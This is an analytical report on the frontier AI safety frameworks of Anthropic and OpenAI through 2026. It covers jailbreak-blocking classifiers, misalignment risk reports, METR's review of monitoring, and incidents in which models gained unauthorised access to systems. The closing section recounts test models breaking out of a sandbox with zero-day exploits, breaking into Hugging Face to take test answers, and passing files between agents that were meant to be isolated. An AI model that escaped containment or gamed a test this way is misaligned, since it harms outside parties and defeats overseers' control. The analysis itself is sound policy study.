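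One weakness in the argument about numbers is that a single insider could publish the stolen weights and give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considered this route but judged it unlikely, partly because the weights would be hard to steal and partly because Anthropic could notice and shut down a public copy.

Anthropic's actual security did include protection against employees with access. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large, this limit would make them slower to copy and a thief easier to detect.

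Version 2.2 was looser, and Anthropic cited no new test or incident to justify the change. The timing supports Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule in order to pass. But Anthropic has not disclosed whether its security would have failed the earlier standard, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that he is right.

### Why Anthropic could not rule out the threshold

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compared what these people could do using the model to what they could do using 2023-level online resources, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

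Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released under ASL-2. The card focuses on biological weapons, which Anthropic considered the priority. The company ran no chemical weapons evaluations of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks.

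In the most direct experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the group using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group using Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing the score of each group that used a model by the control group's score. In two separate virology tests, the models had to complete long sequences of biological design and laboratory planning tasks.

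| Test | Anthropic's reference level | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology test | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 indicates it | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second virology test | Same levels | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

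Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit in the planning trial, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That was sensible because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9. The upper reference level was less useful, because a fivefold uplift over a control score of 25% would require a score of 125%. Anthropic also had an alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8.

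Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. But both models still made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding, and every participant's plan in the planning trial had critical failures. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than earlier Claude models, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. A virology knowledge test was no longer informative because even the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts.

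Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3, the first time it had done so on that basis. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 because Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the more advanced automated biology tests, and red-teamers thought the model was unlikely to help experts substantially with new weapons.

The standard still required considerable judgement, as the decision on Sonnet 4 shows. Both of the model's virology scores were above the level that would have ruled out ASL-3, and participants in the planning trial had used an earlier, probably weaker version. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because the evidence as a whole showed only modest improvement, and said it did not expect further testing to change this.

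After releasing Sonnet 3.7, and before it had the results for Opus 4, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. Anthropic said this gave it time to develop and refine the protections, and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. The advance planning is evidence that the framework affected what the company did. It also meant the safeguards were ready in time, so the release did not test Anthropic's promise to hold back a model whose safeguards were unfinished.

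### How strong the safeguards had to be

The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to make Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading, under which safeguards would have to cover every route or be completely effective, arguing that the burden would be disproportionate. It also set no numerical limit on the remaining risk because it considered confident estimates impossible.

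The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that monitored users' requests and the model's answers in real time. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers checked for jailbreaks afterwards, and Anthropic paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak. It expected most attackers to need help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

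Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the classifiers. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. In automated tests on biology questions, the classifiers Anthropic planned to release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that used known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed could be easier to defeat than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and were designed to block fewer harmless requests.

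Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak found by an expert would help novices. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. Those who used the jailbreak on a model with safeguards did no better than those with only internet search, while those using a model without safeguards did significantly better. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model much less useful, though a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The test covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that others would reduce performance as much.

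Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because the jailbreaks would probably make the model less capable and because Anthropic expected to find and fix them quickly. In 2023, by contrast, it had summarised its commitment as not deploying an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe".

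Whether Opus 4 would have met the 2023 standard is debatable. Red-teamers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, but most of the information these produced was much worse than what a model without safeguards would have given, and Anthropic had fixes available. Under the detailed 2023 text, the test was whether experts could get information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse, so finding a jailbreak would not automatically have meant failure. Still, the earlier wording would have made it harder to accept a forecast that effective jailbreaks would sometimes be publicly available.

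## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: an argued judgement of risk and benefit

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the rule the company had applied when it released Claude Opus 4 nine months earlier. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now promises a smaller set of safeguards that it can maintain alone. Beyond that minimum, it estimates the remaining risk, weighs it against the benefits and explains its decision in a risk report. This is mainly a risk-benefit test, although Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger competitors already create.

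### From required safeguards to a strong argument

The new policy has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
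| Significant help for expert-backed teams to make new types | Extend protections of that strength to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams |
| Enough access and autonomy to sabotage sensitive work, such as the training of later models | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
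| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Pursue a list of security, monitoring and alignment projects | Strong arguments covering outside users, company insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels, but only as names for protections it already has. A "strong argument" resembles a safety case, because the developer chooses its own evidence and has to reach a conclusion about outcomes. Anthropic does not define how strong the argument must be. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about this and thinks regulators or other outside bodies should eventually decide.

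For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee it. It is less confident about the other two thresholds. For new weapons, it thinks a strong argument would probably require Level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which is roughly the level needed to stop states from stealing model weights. This standard was previously one of Anthropic's own commitments and is now only a recommendation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI (Williams and Freund, 2026). Williams and Freund also find that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard. The rewrite loosened what Anthropic would have to do for more dangerous future models.

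Anthropic also changed its definition of catastrophe. The 2023 policy set minimum figures for deaths and damage. Version 3.0 refers instead to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This gives readers of the policy less basis for judging whether a given risk counts. Anthropic addresses the numerical definitions in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

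To keep pressure on itself, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. It will report whether it meets them, but missing a goal does not delay a model.

### Who makes the decision

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic has to estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and state whether a model has crossed the threshold. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

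The policy contains no method for valuing the benefits and does not require Anthropic to stop if they fall short. In the earlier cyberattack example, a developer with this kind of policy could report that its guarded model adds $4 million of harm a year, argue that the benefits are worth more, and release it. Under a fixed limit of $1 million, it would have had to improve its safeguards first.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on development and deployment. They then send the report to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The Board and the Trust have to approve it only if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed. In that case Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with competitors'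 and describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to promote regulation.

This is a check on marginal-risk arguments, which many frameworks leave to management. But executives can avoid it by concluding that the absolute risk is low, so its effectiveness depends largely on whether anyone outside management tests that conclusion.

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but cannot block a release. Version 3.2, in April 2026, strengthened the arrangement by letting the Trust request a review of any report and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 narrowed an internal check.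 Anthropic now promises to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as it had before. It said some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Appendix A of the policy sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic must do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

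| Situation | Commitment | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
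| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when several companies are close together and one of them has poor safeguards, which is the situation it wrote the new policy to deal with. It also does not promise a delay for a model that helps people make biological weapons but falls short of the research threshold. Uncertainty makes a delay less likely too, because the first two commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information.

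In version 3.1, released that April, Anthropic added that it could still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It called this a clarification. The wording leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time, so it is much weaker than the 2023 promise.

### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on the collective actions of all frontier developers. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. A promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe, even if it made one company's models safer. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

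Anthropic also said in its announcement that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive and took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it had little evidence to persuade other companies or governments to do the same. Meanwhile, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

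The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defends it partly by pointing to the old policy's effects inside the company. He thinks the policy worked well for ASL-3, where the goal was demanding but achievable and pushed many teams to help defend the models against jailbreaks. Staff generally understood the later levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. He did not think Anthropic could achieve that in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Because admitting that a model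 had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences, the policy also gave people a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky expects a company to assess risks more honestly if a bad result doesn't oblige it to stop.

His point about incentives is persuasive, but it also applies to the new policy. Anthropic no longer has to fear that an honest assessment will force a pause, but it still has commercial reasons to call a risk low. Calling it low also means that the Board and the Trust don't have to approve a marginal-risk argument.

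### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly rather than quietly break its rules later. His strongest objection is that, under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold and may add a great deal to the danger. The previous policy's exception for competitors applied only when a less careful developer had passed a threshold or was about to.

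The collective-action argument does not fully answer this. It explains why a careful company might keep up with a reckless one, but it is a much weaker reason for a careful company to move ahead. Appendix A addresses the problem only when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. A lead of a few months would probably not qualify.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic will remain more careful than its competitors. If it has to match their speed to stay relevant, it may have to take some of the same risks, which would make its presence at the frontier less valuable. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for a slowdown as outside its control, when its leaders could help create that support by publicly arguing that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund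 make a milder version of this objection. They think the collective-action problem is real, but that by its own logic Anthropic should be doing more to promote regulation.

Williams and Freund nevertheless changed their minds about the rewrite, which they had at first viewed rather negatively. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If it kept the promise to do so, it would either honour it and fall behind, or use the exception for reckless competitors, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an open admission, accompanied by reports that cover internal models, which no other frontier company publishes in a structured way. They still think Anthropic could have promised more with little downside, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or Board approval for releases above a certain capability level. They also worry that other companies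 will weaken their commitments in the same way without publishing similar reports, though OpenAI had already adopted a marginal-risk clause of its own.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise is a separate question from whether the new policy is better. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had dismissed a sceptic by replying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, acknowledged that staff had presented the commitments as much firmer than they proved to be, and called this poor judgement.

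Karnofsky also admits that he wishes the original had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, though he says he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such policies. The critics have the stronger case, because the 2023 text made an exception only for extreme emergencies, and Anthropic added the broader exception for competitors later. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

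Anthropic rewrote its rules after learning that its tests were less conclusive, governments less interested and the later requirements harder to meet than it had expected. None of these reasons is evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had believed, so the rewrite fits the explanation that developers loosened their rules to match what they could do. Unlike some earlier revisions, though, this one came with a detailed explanation and before any model had made it necessary.

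### A narrower threshold for new weapons

The later changes to the chemical and biological thresholds had a more direct effect on existing models. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It kept the threshold for helping people who have basic technical training, which Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached. For new types of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it set the threshold at significant help for groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support.

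Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, replaced the second definition. To cross the threshold, a model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' new releases do not raise it.

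One part of the definition became stricter. The weapon now needs the potential to cause harm comparable to COVID-19, where the old wording required harm far beyond it. But the model must now be able to replace a leading specialist, which is a much higher bar than the old one of giving significant help. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about, but did not cite a test result.

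The difference between the old and new thresholds mattered within three months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, depending on how much damage the resulting weapons could do. Even then, the policy would have required wider protections and advice to policymakers, not a pause. Still, the revision is hard to call a clarification, because it probably changed whether Anthropic's current models met the threshold.

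### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

Version 3.0 contains no threshold for cyberattacks. The previous policy had none either, but Anthropic had promised to keep assessing the danger. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations without explanation, and they suggest that the company may have concluded that such attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

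By then Anthropic's models were becoming very useful for finding security flaws. Project Glasswing, its programme for finding them, turned up 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. The same ability can also help attackers, yet the policy did not specify how capable a model could become before Anthropic had to restrict it.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, only a limited release in 2026. Its policy had no cyber threshold that required this restriction or set a condition for lifting it. Models that Anthropic later released to the general public, such as Claude Fable 5, came with cyber safeguards, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions. But without a threshold, the policy also had no standard for how well those safeguards had to work. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's judgement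 about hacking, whereas for Opus 4 they could compare its biological tests and safeguards with a published requirement.

Restricting the release also did not limit access entirely to trusted users. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems and were using models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data. Trusted access reduces risk only if the developer can control who has access, and here the people who got around that control were suppliers' staff rather than approved customers.

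### The August 2026 risk report

In its second risk report, on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a larger problem with the same contractor systems. It had first deployed its biological classifiers in May 2025, with Opus 4, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could not review the traffic without going back to the original transcripts.

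Anthropic thought that before April someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous behaviour. Outside vendors had vetted the people doing this work, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during the period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. If the scan did not miss much, this is fairly reassuring about what happened. There is still reason to worry about the safeguards, because Anthropic inferred an "increased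 likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The gap also casts doubt on how well Anthropic had applied its earlier rule. Version 2.2 allowed lighter protections for sufficiently trusted users if Anthropic combined access controls with monitoring. Poorly vetted contractors whose conversations nobody logged seem to fall outside that exception. The tests that supported the release of Opus 4 measured how well the classifiers blocked attacks, so they did not cover traffic that never reached the classifiers.

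Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of that earlier chemical and biological risk from very low to low. The February report shows a weakness of argued judgements, which can be careful about every route they examine and still be wrong because they leave one out. But the requirement to publish regular reports led Anthropic to correct the record publicly. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

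Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. On 30 July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) later added a fourth. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond its instructions and affected real people or organisations.

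### What METR made of the argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest example so far of the kind of argument that replaced fixed safety levels. It rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that Anthropic's training and tests make it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such a model, so this part of the case depends heavily on the model not being misaligned. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which is harder to detect, the report relies more on monitoring and other controls.

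Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

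METR thus agreed with Anthropic's rating but rejected much of the support for it. An argument from limited capability is reasonable for the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic already had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. To give a much stronger successor the same rating, Anthropic would have to rely on its evidence about alignment and monitoring, which METR found inadequate.

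The review was also less independent than the formal process in Anthropic's policy. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their findings. Under the formal process, it can only stop reviewers from revealing confidential information. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

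Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The policy considers a report significantly redacted if it omits information that a safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that readers cannot meaningfully assess its conclusions. Withholding these examples arguably meets that definition, but the policy requires outside review only if the model has also crossed the automated-research threshold.

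## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has had a written threshold for cyberattacks since December 2023, whereas Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without one. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the finding. The company had never applied its rules to a model at that level, and the published framework did not yet specify which safeguards such a model would need.

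### A score after safeguards

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta on 18 December 2023, covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and what OpenAI called model autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive with little human help. Each had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model counted as medium risk for cyberattacks if it made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time they needed for key tasks. It counted as high risk if it could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. It counted as critical risk if it could do the same for flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

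OpenAI planned to score each model on the same tests with and without safeguards. The versions without safeguards included some that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse to see the worst they could do. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower. It could keep developing the model only if that score was high or lower, except for work to make it safer. If the score without safeguards was critical, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

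This rule stated a maximum level of residual risk, which the Seoul commitments later left out. The method of measuring that risk was weaker, because repeating a capability test can detect the effect of safeguards that stop the model from answering, but not of safeguards that act on people, such as banning suspicious accounts. For example, OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties might lower the risk to medium, but a trusted customer who repeated the tests would get the same score as before. OpenAI also called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

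A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company reviewed the findings, the chief executive made the final decision, and the board could overrule it. OpenAI promised independent audits of the scores and recommended safety drills at least once a year. A team that wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against the change.

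### Version 2: two thresholds and "sufficiently minimize"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Critical threshold is for models that create an unprecedented kind of threat.

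| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Score of medium or lower with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Score of high or lower with safeguards on | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then hold during development |
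| Method of judging safeguards | Repeat the capability tests | Assess how well each safeguard works |
| Exception for competitors | None | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions |

OpenAI said it rewrote the framework mainly because its models would soon be dangerous enough to need reliable safeguards. Until then, it said, the models' limited capabilities had made them safe to release. It also called the old method of retesting a model with its safeguards in place "flawed", and replaced it with a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each, and assesses how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the decision.

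The new method resembles a safety case and can include safeguards that the old one left out, so the correction was reasonable. But OpenAI also dropped the level that a model with safeguards had to reach. In the earlier cyberattack example, the model that adds $4 million of harm a year would pass or fail depending on whether the group considered that "sufficiently" small. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently" means in practice. Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found the new structure more sensible but thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards mostly give no required level of assurance.

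Some definitions became stricter. A model now reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is far easier than doing so in all software. OpenAI also began to require safeguards against the model itself, as well as its users, before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. For biology, it set the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

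Other changes loosened the framework. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. Version 2 also dropped a provision in the 2023 text that treated a model as critical if its help enabled anyone at all to make a known biological or chemical weapon.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that political manipulation mostly requires society-wide solutions and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would rely on usage policies and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response does not excuse the company from doing its part. The original critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. If such a model is possible, it could plausibly cause severe harm, so OpenAI's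 reasoning is stronger for ordinary political messaging than for a model at that level.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

The marginal-risk clause applies if another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
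- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires little of OpenAI when the rival is careless. Suppose a rival has released the hypothetical cyberattack model with no safeguards, and OpenAI has an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90% of the added harm. If OpenAI weakened those safeguards to stop only 20%, it would still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers could already use the rival's model. The clause therefore has the same weaknesses as other marginal-risk tests.

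When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about those companies' safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a marginal-risk argument when it uses one to formally lower a requirement, but not when the same comparison only influences the group's judgement.

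### The first High models

OpenAI first needed the new safeguards for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it announced that it was preparing with outside experts. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High. This was a precaution, like Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 two months earlier.

In December 2025, Coulton's *OpenAI* reported that the company was also planning as though its new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cyberattacks. In March, it extended the safeguards for that level to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was also High.

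### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July, after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an AI agent.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server.

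They found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in the program that ran this server. They exploited it and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more zero-days, they broke into its systems and took the solutions from a production database. OpenAI concluded that they had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and were not pursuing a wider aim.

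A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds details from OpenAI's later investigation. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated by leaving files for one another on the package server. The server failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

OpenAI had warned in version 2 of the framework that a model with strong cyber abilities and enough autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. It had also correctly placed Sol at High. But at that level, it required safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a capability test inside the research network did not clearly count. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover all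 tool use in research.

Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is reassuring about its public products but much less so about research, because developers often have to switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. During those tests, they depend heavily on containment.

OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction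 to Hugging Face specifically, but it later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. In this case, the incident exposed a specific weakness, and OpenAI tightened the corresponding controls before it rewrote the rule.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

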